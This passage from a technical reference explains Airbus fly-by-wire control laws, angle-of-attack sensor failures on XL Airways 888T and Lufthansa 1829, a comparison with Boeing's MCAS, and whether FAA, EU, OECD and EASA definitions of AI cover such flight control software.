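| Direct | Elevator angle | None | Failure of all three air-data units |
| Mechanical backup | Stabilizer angle, by trim wheel | None | Loss of all electrical power |

The triggers for alternate and direct law come from the Flight Safety Foundation, and the last row comes from FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for a flight simulator. Other combinations of failures can also trigger these laws. *Flight Control Laws* explains that the mechanical backup is mainly for keeping the airplane under control while the crew resets the computers.

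In alternate law, the stick still commands a load factor, and the limit on load factor remains. But stall warnings replace the stall protection, so a pilot can stall the airplane, as on a conventional airliner. Air France Flight 447, an A330, stalled in alternate law in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors.

In direct law, elevator movement depends only on stick movement and the position of the flaps and slats. Auto-trim stops, and the pilots' displays show USE MAN PITCH TRIM. Another law covers extreme attitudes, such as a nose more than 50 degrees above the horizon. According to The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, this law also lacks auto-trim and keeps only the load factor protection.

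### Several computers, built differently

Five computers control the A320's elevators, ailerons and spoilers: two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs). One of the five is enough to fly the airplane safely. Two flight augmentation computers handle the rudder. The A330 instead has three primary and two secondary computers.

Each of the five computers has two separate channels, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. The command channel calculates an order for the control surface, and the monitor channel does its own calculation and checks the result. If the two disagree by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects and another takes over, with little or no jerk. A very tight threshold would disconnect healthy computers, because the channels run slightly out of step and sensors are never exact, but a loose one would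 let real errors through to the elevator.

This arrangement detects a broken circuit, but two identical channels could share a programming mistake and produce the same wrong answer. Airbus therefore used different designs, an approach engineers call dissimilarity. On the A320, Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around one type of microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around another. The two channels in each type of computer also run different software, for a total of four programs. The ELACs run the elaborate normal laws, while the SECs have only simpler ones.

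Aviation rules do not clearly require a system to tolerate design errors, but Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having dissimilar computers helped. On one, an A320's air conditioning failed and the heat knocked out both ELACs, because one batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On the other, an unusual fault in one component temporarily stopped all three of an A340's primary computers. Both faults were in hardware, so they are good evidence for using different hardware but weaker evidence that separately written software catches programming errors.

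Some faults have got past these defenses, including those behind the sudden dives of Qantas Flight 72, an A330, in 2008 and the brief descent of a JetBlue A320 in October 2025. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) connects the JetBlue descent with an elevator aileron computer (ELAC).

### Voting among three sensors

The A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes, one for each air-data unit. According to the BFU, the ELACs average the three readings and reject any unit whose reading is too far from the average. While units 1 and 2 both pass, the control laws use only those two, and the third serves as a check.

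If two sensors read 4 degrees and the third reads 10, the average is 6, so the third is 4 degrees from the average and the others are 2 degrees from it. Whenever two readings agree, the remaining one is twice as far from the average as either of them, so it reaches the rejection threshold first as the gap grows. That is the right result if one sensor is faulty, as on the Lion Air airplane. But if two sensors' vanes have frozen at 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 10, the computer rejects the only good sensor.

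### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T

On November 27, 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France with seven people on board. BEA's *Information Sheet I* describes the flight as a check of the airplane's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered two of them. The water froze at about 32,000 feet and locked the vanes of sensors 1 and 2 at around 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising.

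*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces much of the BEA's final report. The crew's list included a check of the low-speed protections, in which the pilot slows the aircraft until they activate. Airbus specified 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet during the approach. They had no test-flight training and had already had to change the program because of air traffic control.

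The captain let the speed fall and pulled back, expecting the protection to engage. The true angle of attack rose toward a stall, but the two readings in use stayed near 4 degrees, far below AlphaProt. The speed display was also misleading. The computers calculate the minimum speeds from the current airspeed and angle of attack. Because the angle readings were stuck, those minimums stayed at the same fraction of the airspeed and fell as the airplane slowed.

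Auto-trim kept adjusting the stabilizer as the airplane slowed, moving it from 4.4 to 11.2 degrees nose-up, its electrical limit, in about 35 seconds. A working protection would have stopped the nose-up trim at AlphaProt. At 99 knots, the third sensor, which still worked, triggered the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and then pushed the stick forward, but the airplane began to roll from side to side. The rolling made the airspeed readings diverge so much that the computers treated all three air-data units as failed and switched to direct law.

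That change shut off auto-trim while the stabilizer was still fully nose-up. The display showed an instruction to trim by hand, but nobody turned the trim wheel. Engine thrust and the stabilizer pushed the nose up to 57 degrees, and the airspeed fell below 40 knots. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning, and everyone on board died in the crash.

The BEA attributed the accident to a loss of control after the crew improvised a demonstration of protections that the blocked sensors had disabled. The airplane estimates its weight both from the angle of attack and from the fuel it has burned. The two estimates differed, and a CHECK GW message appeared in the cockpit, but the crew did not notice it. As with Boeing's AOA DISAGREE alert, the comparison did not affect the control law.

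### Lufthansa Flight 1829

Six years later, the same kind of fault wrongly triggered the protection. On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321, left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. According to an Airbus analysis in the BFU's interim report, vanes 1 and 2 froze eight minutes after takeoff, at about 19,500 feet and −35 °C. From then on, the control law used an angle of attack stuck at 4.5 degrees.

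That reading caused no problem at first, but as the airplane climbed, its Mach number rose and AlphaProt fell, reaching 4.2 degrees shortly before 31,000 feet. The pilots noticed the protection band on the speed display rising unusually fast, and the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The protection activates at AlphaProt when the autopilot is off, but one degree above it when the autopilot is on, so disengaging the autopilot triggered the protection immediately and the nose dropped.

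Normally, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, and the law stops pushing the nose down once the reading falls to AlphaProt. Here the reading was stuck too high, so the law kept commanding nose-down however far the nose dropped.

The co-pilot pulled back, which raised the angle of attack that the law was aiming for. If that target rises evenly from AlphaProt with the stick released to AlphaMax with the stick fully back, then at Mach 0.675 it matched the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees at (4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) = 0.19, or about a fifth of full travel. But the airplane was gaining speed, which lowered both limits, so the co-pilot had to pull farther for the same effect. By Mach 0.79, holding level flight took two-thirds of full back stick. If AlphaMax had fallen below 4.5 degrees, even full back stick could not have stopped the nose from dropping, which is the worst case that EASA's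 *AD 2015-0135R3* (2018) warns of.

The airplane was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the commander took over and pulled the sidestick fully back, and it leveled off near 27,000 feet. About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the ELACs rejected unit 3, whose sensor was the only one still working. The commander had to keep pulling for more than 50 minutes. Trimming could not relieve the load because the protection allowed no more nose-up trim than was set when it activated.

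The crew found no applicable procedure in the handbook and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The crew first switched off unit 3, which changed nothing because the computers had already rejected it. The technicians then looked at the sensor values the airplane had transmitted, suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen, and suggested switching off unit 2. With only one unit left, the computers could no longer compare sources and changed to alternate law. The protection stopped, auto-trim and the autopilot worked again, and the airplane landed safely in Munich.

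### Comparison with MCAS

| | Lufthansa 1829 | MCAS accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| False reading | Two of three vanes frozen at about the same angle | One of two sensors reading too high |
| Why the law acted | AlphaProt fell below the frozen reading | The reading was above the threshold once the flaps were up |
| What it moved | The elevator, for as long as the error lasted | The stabilizer, by up to 2.5° per cycle |
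| Effect of pulling back | Stopped the descent | Did not stop MCAS |
| How to regain control | Switch off a second air-data unit | Trim nose-up, then cut off the stabilizer motor |

Both laws pushed the nose down because they had received a false angle of attack, and each responded as its designers had specified. The Lion Air sensor was badly calibrated, while the BEA concluded that an impact, probably with a bird, had broken the vane on Ethiopian 302, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*. On the Airbus, unlike the MAX, two sensors had to fail at once and in nearly the same way.

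The pilots' control over the law also differed. The Lufthansa commander's stick and the protection acted through the same elevator command, so pulling back directly changed the law's target. On the MAX, pulling back could only oppose MCAS with the smaller elevator. But part of the Airbus crew's advantage came from having a safe altitude and almost an hour to get help, while the MAX crews had minutes and were close to the ground.

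### Why two sensors could fail together

Redundancy makes a double failure very rare only if the failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each vane freezes once in 100,000 flight hours. If the vanes fail independently, two particular ones will freeze in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. In 2006, Traverse and colleagues put the total flight time of all Airbus fly-by-wire airplanes at just over 40 million hours, so a double freeze should almost never have happened, even in a much larger fleet. But vanes on one airplane go through the same rinse and the same cold air, and the three on the Lufthansa A321 were also the same model.

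Another warning came between the two flights. The FAA's emergency directive of December 2012, which *US FAA and EASA issue Emergency Airworthiness Directive on Airbus A320 family* (2012) reprints, describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors with a certain type of mounting plate jammed during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and the protection activated as the Mach number rose, much as it later did on the Lufthansa flight. EASA had airlines replace those plates on the A320 family in 2013, but that did not protect the control law against sensors that jammed for other reasons.

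After Lufthansa 1829, EASA ordered an emergency procedure for the A320 family in December 2014, and a matching one for the A330 and A340 in *AD 2014-0267-E* (2014). Crews were to switch off two of the three air-data units to put the airplane in alternate law. EASA then required the captain's and first officer's sensors on many A320-family airplanes to be replaced with a model that works better in heavy rain. It let some airlines keep the old model in the standby position, which in effect gave those airplanes dissimilar sensors.

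Airbus also changed the ELAC software. Version L97+ monitors the sensors more closely to detect blockages, including several at once, and the FAA required it to prevent the protection from activating by mistake. A later FAA rule, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019), called for upgrades to all ELACs on the A320-family models it covered, again because of multiple blocked sensors. According to a reply to Rocket3837 (2023) in the pilots' forum thread *A320 AOA*, the software checks whether each angle-of-attack reading is consistent with the measured load factor. This account is unofficial, but such a check could expose two frozen vanes even when they agree, because their readings would stay the same while the load factor changed. Boeing's 2026 monitors for the MAX work on a similar principle.

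## Definitions of AI applied to flight control laws

The authorities behind several official definitions of AI mostly explain the term as involving learning or automated reasoning, and neither MCAS nor Airbus normal law does either. Without those explanations, the definitions seem to cover any system that reads sensors, calculates a result and moves a control surface without a pilot's approval, as both of these do.

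### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is the agency's plan for judging the safety of AI in aircraft. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make estimations, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for "human-defined objectives". The wording closely follows the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a US law.

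The FAA's sentence, read literally, covers MCAS. Boeing's engineers gave the software an objective, at first a heavier control column and later also better behavior near a stall, and the software determines when and how far the stabilizer moves. Normal law fits just as well, because the pilot uses the stick to set an objective, such as a load factor of 1.2 g, and the computers determine the elevator angle.

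The next sentence of the definition is harder to satisfy. It describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, turning what they perceive into "model inference" by automated analysis, and using that to formulate options. MCAS compares one reading with a threshold, looks up a limit in a table, and issues a single command. The A320 comes closer when it estimates its weight from the angle of attack, because the formula it needs, which links lift, airspeed and angle, is a model. But engineers took that formula from aerodynamics they already understood.

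The rest of the roadmap uses a narrower idea of AI. The FAA is mainly concerned there with systems that are "learned, rather than designed". In ordinary engineering, a designer starts from a requirement for the whole airplane, derives requirements for each system and then for its software, and checks every level against the one above. For MCAS, the chain of requirements could run from the FAA's rule on column force, to a function that trims the nose down at a high angle of attack, to a rate of 0.27 degrees per second. Someone can explain why each number is there, even if the explanation rests on a bad assumption. A neural network may have thousands of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and the FAA points out that nobody can trace them to a higher-level requirement.

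Either AI or ordinary automation can handle collision avoidance in the cockpit. The older system, TCAS, warns pilots of nearby aircraft using algorithms that people designed around particular scenarios. For its successor, ACAS X, developers used machine learning to produce weighted models of risk. The FAA gives ACAS X as an example of AI already in use and describes TCAS as the scenario-based design it replaced. Both systems do the same job, so the FAA must be classifying them by how developers arrived at the rules.

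The roadmap also treats automation separately from AI, saying that problems between pilots and automation should count as automation problems unless AI adds a risk that other automation would not. It divides AI into models that developers train and then freeze and models that keep learning in service. A control law that people wrote by hand fits neither category. The FAA does say that AI systems "often" gain capabilities through learning, which leaves some room for AI that doesn't learn. Still, the roadmap as a whole gives little support for including MCAS or normal law in its scope because of the opening sentence.

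### The seven elements of the EU definition

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, but going through the elements shows why flight control laws are difficult to classify.

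| Element | MCAS | Airbus normal law |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Designed for some autonomy | Yes, it trims without a command | Yes, it corrects for gusts and limits what the pilot can command |
| May adapt after deployment | No, but this is optional | No, but this is optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Implicit at most | Explicit, such as a target load factor |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No, on the Commission's reading | No, on the Commission's reading |
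| Outputs such as predictions or decisions | Yes, when and how far to trim | Yes, where to put each surface |
| Outputs can influence an environment | Yes | Yes |

"Machine-based" means that the system depends on computation, so the elevator down spring fails the first requirement. The autonomy requirement is easy to meet because the Commission accepts any system with "some reasonable degree" of independence from human involvement, including one that needs a person to enter data by hand.

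The Airbus flight controls are not adaptive in the sense used in recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to self-learning that changes a system's behavior during use. Their gains vary with speed, and the computers can switch from normal to alternate law in flight, after which the same stick movement can produce a different result. But Airbus engineers wrote both laws and the conditions for switching in advance. Adaptiveness does not decide whether a system is AI under the Act, because the definition says only that an AI system "may" adapt.

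The two systems differ most on objectives. The Commission's guidelines distinguish a system's internal objectives from its maker's purpose. Normal law contains a target and continuously works to reduce the gap between that target and the measured motion. Boeing intended MCAS to make the column feel heavier, but the software contains no target and never measures the force on the column. It moves the stabilizer by an amount from a table and stops. One could deduce an objective from that behavior, which the guidelines allow. Normal law still fits the definition better, although MCAS is the one that became known as an AI failure.

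The output elements don't exclude much either. The Commission describes a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, and the A320's weight estimate fits that description. It describes a decision as a conclusion or choice that a system makes in a process traditionally handled by human judgment. Pilots have always judged when to trim, so automatic trimming fits too. Inference is therefore the only element that could exclude either system.

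### The argument for exclusion

The Act requires that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Commission takes "infers how to" to refer mainly to the building of a system, when developers use certain techniques to obtain a model or algorithm. Recital 12 names two groups of techniques: machine learning, and approaches that reason from encoded knowledge. This differs from the everyday sense of "infer", in which MCAS could be said to infer from a high angle-of-attack reading that the wing is near a stall.

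Under the same recital, the definition should exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This is close to a description of MCAS. People chose the threshold, the rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the 2.5-degree maximum and the five-second wait, and the computer carries out the steps. Normal law is far longer and runs continuously, but people also defined how it tracks load factor, its limits on bank and pitch, and the point at which the stick begins to command angle of attack.

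The guidelines strengthen the exclusion by ruling out "basic data processing", meaning software that follows fixed human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage. Their examples are databases, spreadsheets and survey software. None of these controls a physical machine, so anyone applying the passage to an airplane has to argue by analogy.

The Commission's chess program is a better comparison. It uses minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves, assumes the opponent will always pick the best reply, and chooses the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The Commission places this program outside the definition because it applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data. MCAS does much less, since it never compares alternative actions or looks ahead. If the chess program is not AI, it is hard to see how MCAS could be.

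### The trouble with expert systems

The Commission counts some systems as AI even when people wrote every rule in them, so human authorship of the rules isn't enough to exclude a system from the definition. One such system is an expert system, which stores specialists' knowledge as rules and uses a general reasoning program, called an inference engine, to apply them to each case. The guidelines give early medical diagnosis systems as a prominent example.

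Suppose that engineers built an expert system to diagnose faulty angle-of-attack sensors and gave it three rules:

1. If the load factor changes and a vane's reading does not, that vane is stuck.
2. If two vanes are stuck, the angle-of-attack data is unreliable.
3. If the data is unreliable, recommend switching off two air-data units.

With the readings from Lufthansa Flight 1829, the engine would apply the first rule to vane 1 and again to vane 2, then the second rule, then the third, although nobody wrote down that sequence. The rules state facts about sensors, and the engine determines which of them apply and what follows. If engineers later added a rule about sensor heaters, the engine could combine it with the others without further programming. MCAS's rules, by contrast, are instructions that its programmers put in a fixed order. Recital 12's reference to rules for executing operations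 seems to reflect this difference.

The difference lies more in how developers build the software than in what it does. A programmer could turn the three rules above into ordinary code that gives the same recommendation for every set of readings. Only one version would be AI, but a pilot could not tell the two apart.

In practice, the original MCAS logic differs from an expert system in size. It has about six yes-or-no conditions: in the air, autopilot off, flaps up, angle-of-attack reading above the threshold, trim switch pressed, and five seconds elapsed. Those make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which an engineer can check one by one. An expert system that draws on 40 such facts has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. No one can list what it would conclude in every case, so it may well reach conclusions that its builders never considered. Counting combinations leaves out the order of events over time, which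 led to the repeated MCAS activations. But the difference in size explains why an authority might want special rules for a large knowledge base and accept ordinary ones for a short program.

The guidelines do not apply the distinction consistently. They list searching and sorting among the operations an expert system uses to reason, but exclude a chess program that searches and a database that sorts. They classify expert systems as AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how those differ.

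### Criticism of the guidelines

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organization, objected to other parts of the text when the Commission first published it in February 2025. The ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that recital 12 treats inference as going beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modeling. Yet the guidelines describe some optimization methods as both able to infer and basic data processing. The ICCL also argues that logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the guidelines appear to exclude, falls under the Act when it helps decide, for example, who receives public benefits.

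The ICCL most sharply criticizes two of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems from the definition. The first is that long-established use may indicate basic data processing, and the second is that a basic statistical rule could match the system's performance. The ICCL calls the first reason "bizarre" and says that a system's age should be irrelevant. The Commission kept both passages in the July 2025 version.

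Flight controls support the ICCL's argument about age. Airbus's normal law has flown since 1988 and MCAS since 2017, so a test based on years of use could exclude Airbus's law from the definition of AI but leave MCAS in doubt, even though people wrote both in the same way. Recital 12 gives a sounder reason for excluding them, and it carries more weight than the age test because EU lawmakers adopted it with the Act.

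### When software chooses the numbers

The word "solely" in recital 12 makes it harder to classify a control law whose form is chosen by engineers but whose best numerical values are found by a computer. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) lists the optimization of flight control laws among the typical uses of machine learning, so this case is realistic.

The wing-leveling autopilot from the start of this reference multiplies the bank angle by 0.5 and the roll rate by 0.25. If a learning program had settled on those two multipliers after flying through 100,000 simulated gusts, the law in the airplane would be identical to the one an engineer worked out by hand, and just as easy to check for stability. But people would not have defined its rules by themselves.

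It is unclear whether such a law counts as AI under the guidelines. They exclude physics-based systems in which machine learning estimates parameters for an established model, and the autopilot's two multipliers seem similar to such parameters. But the guidelines exclude these systems because the learning only makes the computation more efficient and doesn't change how the system makes decisions, whereas a different multiplier does change how the airplane flies. By the FAA's reasoning, two learned numbers would cause little concern because an engineer can still relate each of them to a requirement, but the concern would grow with the number of learned values.

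Published accounts describe MCAS and Airbus's normal law as the work of engineers using analysis, simulation and flight tests. Nothing in them suggests that a machine learned any part of either law, so the classification of the two doesn't depend on whether a machine-learned control law counts as AI.

### The OECD's definition

The EU took most of its wording from the OECD, which revised its own definition in November 2023. The OECD also defines an AI system as one that works toward explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. It adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

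The points above about the seven elements also apply to the OECD's definition, except that it has no equivalent of the line in recital 12 about rules that people wrote. Whether MCAS qualifies depends entirely on the words "infers how to generate outputs", and a reader who takes inference to mean any calculation from an input could count MCAS as AI.

The reason given in one of the OECD monitor's AI-generated entries, that MCAS "infers from sensor inputs", relies on roughly this interpretation. The phrase resembles the definition but omits "how to". MCAS receives a sensor reading and produces a trim command, but Boeing's engineers, not MCAS, worked out how to get from one to the other.

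In the same OECD entry, one news summary classes MCAS as AI because it automatically controls flight parameters, and another because of "its autonomous decision-making". Of the monitor's explanations, only the one about inference resembles the part of the definition that best distinguishes AI from other software.

### EASA's changing definition

EASA's first roadmap defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human". This definition is broad enough to cover almost any cockpit automation. Airbus's normal law trims the airplane and holds its path in gusts, which a pilot would otherwise have to do. MCAS pushes the nose down at a high angle of attack, as pilots learn to do near a stall.

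Yet in the same document, EASA did not treat such systems as AI. The foreword describes fly-by-wire as the last great change in aviation, in the 1980s, and AI as the next. A later passage calls cockpit automation and AI "two different topics". EASA's detailed plans concerned machine learning, because the usual ways of checking software don't work on a model that has learned from data.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) replaced this definition with one from the draft EU AI Act. The new definition covers technology that can, for human-defined objectives, generate outputs such as decisions that influence its environment. It does not require inference. EASA described it as "even wider", and read literally it includes MCAS, normal law and much other equipment.

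The roadmap narrows this by separately defining an "AI-based system" as one developed with a technique from any of three groups listed in the draft Act: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. EASA widened its plans to all three partly because some companies were returning to knowledge-based AI because of aviation's strict safety standards. MCAS uses a threshold and a timer, which don't belong to any of the groups, so it is not an AI-based system in this sense.

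But the statistical group covered equipment that few engineers would call AI. It included Bayesian estimation, which updates an estimate as new evidence arrives. Kalman filters do this with noisy sensor readings, and aircraft navigation systems have used them for decades. Under that definition, an airplane could have had an AI-based navigation unit and an ordinary flight control computer, even if the navigation unit used older technology.

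The 2023 roadmap's glossary does not settle whether MCAS and normal law are AI. It defines automation as the use of control systems and information technology to reduce the need for human input, which fits both, but it does not say that automation and AI exclude each other. It defines inference as feeding an input to "the AI model" and computing the output, so one must already know that a system is AI to apply the term. Its definition of a decision, taken from dictionaries, is a choice someone makes after thinking about several possibilities. Most software would not meet that standard, including a comparison with a threshold.

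EASA addressed existing software more directly in 2024. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, the agency's guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning, says that rule-based algorithms it has already certified "are not the target". EASA wanted to identify techniques that need guidance beyond the existing methods, and it promised to define the boundary for each type of AI later. Authorities had already certified MCAS and normal law, which both follow rules, so this is the clearest statement from an aviation regulator that such systems fall outside its AI work. But the statement only sets the scope of the guidance, so some of those algorithms could still be AI in a broad sense.

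By November 2025 the definition had changed again. EASA slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describe AI as technology that "infers from the inputs received how to generate outputs", in line with the final AI Act. In 2026 EASA proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to symbolic (logic- and knowledge-based) AI, and invited comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

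According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the proposal's opening chapters, the proposal also distinguishes symbolic AI from ordinary software. In a traditional rule-based program, people write every rule into the code and can trace each one. In a knowledge-based system, a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge, so EASA wants additional checks. This is a secondhand account of a proposal, but the distinction handles expert systems better than the Commission's guidelines do because it specifies what the engine adds. Under this distinction, MCAS and normal law are ordinary software.

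Read alone, the headline sentences of EASA's 2020 and 2023 definitions thus include both systems, while the most natural reading of the 2025 definition excludes them. The agency's practical position changed much less. In another 2026 paper, EASA still gave much the same reason as the FAA for treating AI separately, namely that requirements may not fully describe the behavior of a system that learned from data.

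### How the AI Incident Database labels MCAS

The annotator of the AI Incident Database's entry on the Lion Air 610 crash, which killed 189 people, was unsure whether MCAS used machine learning. But an automated classification on the same page lists "AI" as the main cause of the harm and categorizes the crash as a lack of capability or robustness. The entry also includes Ethiopian 302, which the editors have not reviewed, as a variant, meaning a similar case involving the same system.

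Indonesian investigators answered the annotator's question in 2019 by describing the control law's conditions, rates and limits, and the FAA also described them in 2020. Those descriptions account for the stabilizer movements on the flight recorders without a learned component. The AI Incident Database still carried the annotator's note in 2026, when it added a news report about a jury awarding $49.5 million to the family of a passenger on the Ethiopian flight.

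Keeping the entry can be defended because people who build AI can learn from a system that acted repeatedly on one bad sensor, and because one of the articles the database collected has "AI Safety" in its title. But the entry could distort statistics drawn from the database. A researcher adding up deaths caused by AI could include all 346 people killed in the two crashes, who would dominate the total because the field has few mass-casualty events.

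A definition that counted MCAS as AI because it acts on sensor data would also have to count Airbus's normal law. The first news report in the entry, from the *New Zealand Herald*, compares the Lion Air crash with the loss of an A320 near Perpignan in 2008, when a control law also responded to false angle-of-attack readings. Under that definition, Perpignan would be a fatal AI accident ten years before Lion Air.

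### A thermostat, an autopilot and an expert system

The two catalogs suggest two simple tests for whether a system is AI. One, from the annotator's note, is whether it used machine learning or similar modern methods instead of rules. The other, from the OECD monitor's entries, is whether it infers from sensor inputs or acts on them automatically.

A basic thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. It has an objective that a person set, reads a sensor, and changes the temperature of a real room. It therefore counts as AI under the monitor's test and the FAA's opening sentence. It also meets EASA's first definition, because someone would otherwise have to turn the heating on. Hardly anyone wants a definition that broad, and it would not help an engineer work out how to check a system.

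| System | Machine learning or similar? | Infers from or acts on sensor inputs? | AI under the EU Act, read with recital 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Wing-leveling autopilot | No | Yes | No |
| MCAS | No | Yes | No |
| Airbus normal law | No | Yes | No |
| Medical expert system | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| NASA's neural-network flight control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions classify the autopilot the same way as the thermostat. The autopilot is more elaborate, but an engineer chose both of its multipliers. However, calling a system an autopilot doesn't settle whether it is AI, because AI can also perform autopilot functions, as the FAA notes.

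The annotator's test excludes expert systems because they use rules, although the EU and EASA both count them as AI. The monitor's test could exclude them too. With a medical expert system, for example, a doctor types in the patient's symptoms and reads the diagnosis on a screen, so the system has no sensors and takes no action of its own. The test could therefore leave out one of the oldest kinds of AI while including thermostats.

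The EU also doesn't count very simple learning from data as AI. A thermostat that learned a household's habits from months of data would probably be AI under the Act. The Commission's guidelines might exclude one that only averaged last week's waking times and turned on the heating half an hour earlier, since they exclude systems that predict tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The sensor monitors that Boeing developed for the MAX 10, which are newer than MCAS, are the hardest to classify of the flight control software described so far. They encode what engineers know about healthy and damaged vanes and diagnose problems such as a bird strike from symptoms, much as a medical expert system diagnoses a patient. If Boeing's software runs its five checks in an order set by programmers, it is ordinary automation by the same reasoning as MCAS. If a general inference engine combined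 the same checks, the software would come under the symbolic AI in EASA's 2026 proposal, even if it blocked exactly the same readings.

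## Automation, autonomy and who has the final say

Definitions of AI mostly classify systems by how they were built. They don't specify how much a system may do without permission, which matters more to a pilot.

### Automation, autonomy and authority

In 1991 the researcher Charles Billings described automation as a process that "controls a function or task without human intervention". MCAS easily fits this definition, which MITRE, a US research organization, says the field has widely accepted. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard for equipment the agency buys, adds the condition that a human formerly carried out the function. MCAS fits that less well, because pilots have always trimmed, but making the control column heavier was never their job.

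In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. It calls a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions "advanced automation". MCAS belongs in that second category because it could not take on a new purpose or start working with the flaps out, and the Airbus control laws belong there too. EASA expected aviation to reach autonomy, as it defines the term, most probably only after 2050.

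The same roadmap defines authority as the ability to make decisions and act without approval from anyone else involved. Flight control engineers also use the word for how far a function can move a control surface. The original MCAS had a great deal of authority in both senses, because it acted without anyone's approval and could move the stabilizer to the end of its travel.

A system's authority has little to do with its sophistication. MCAS compared one number with a threshold, yet it could move the airplane's stabilizer without a pilot's command. A neural network with millions of weights might analyze radar images and recommend a route around a storm but have no authority, because the airplane keeps its course until a pilot changes it.

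EASA's levels for AI are based on how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system supports a person, who makes the decisions and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority, and the person monitors it remotely or not at all. If the scheme applied to MCAS, the system would not fit Level 2 well. Boeing could have cited the trim switches as a means of override, but a crew that had never heard of MCAS could hardly have had full oversight of it.

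### Ten levels of automation

An older and finer scale comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how much. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

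They used a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. A level 7 system always informs the human afterward, a level 8 system does so only on request, and a level 9 system does so only if its program calls for it. At level 10 the computer ignores the human.

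A stall warning, an autopilot, MCAS and the Airbus protections all gather and analyze data automatically, so they differ only in the last two stages. The levels here are approximate.

| System | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | The pilot, though the warning implies lowering the nose | The pilot | 4 |
| Autopilot holding an altitude | The autopilot, to meet a target the pilot selected | The autopilot | 7 |
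| Original MCAS | MCAS | MCAS | 8 or 9 |
| Airbus angle-of-attack protection | The control law, once the stick asks for too much | The control law | 10, as far as the stick is concerned |

The last two rows show a weakness in the scale, which combines what the system shows the pilot with whether the pilot can stop it. MCAS had no message of its own, but it stopped whenever a pilot pressed the trim switches. The Airbus protection appears as a band on the speed display, but the pilot cannot take the airplane past AlphaMax by pulling back harder. MCAS therefore gets a lower number than the Airbus protection, even though pilots could see the Airbus protection and had trained with it.

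The scale is also an uncertain guide to how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial processes, report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting results in that work. They agree with an earlier critic that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators of complex systems do. A level can describe how Boeing divided the work between MCAS and the crew, but it can't predict whether the crew would cope.

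### Was MCAS autonomous by accident?

John McDermid, who directed a program on the safety of autonomous systems, argued in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that MCAS was in effect an autonomous system, though Boeing may never have conceived it as one, because it made decisions about stall without involving the pilots. At the time of the first accident, the pilots did not know it existed.

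The argument depends on the unstated premise that any system which acts on such decisions without involving people is autonomous. That premise is false under EASA's definition. It would also make the wing-leveling autopilot autonomous, and perhaps even the elevator down spring, which lowers the nose of a slowing airplane without involving anyone. The pilots' ignorance doesn't help to establish autonomy either, since the spring would work the same way whether or not they knew about it.

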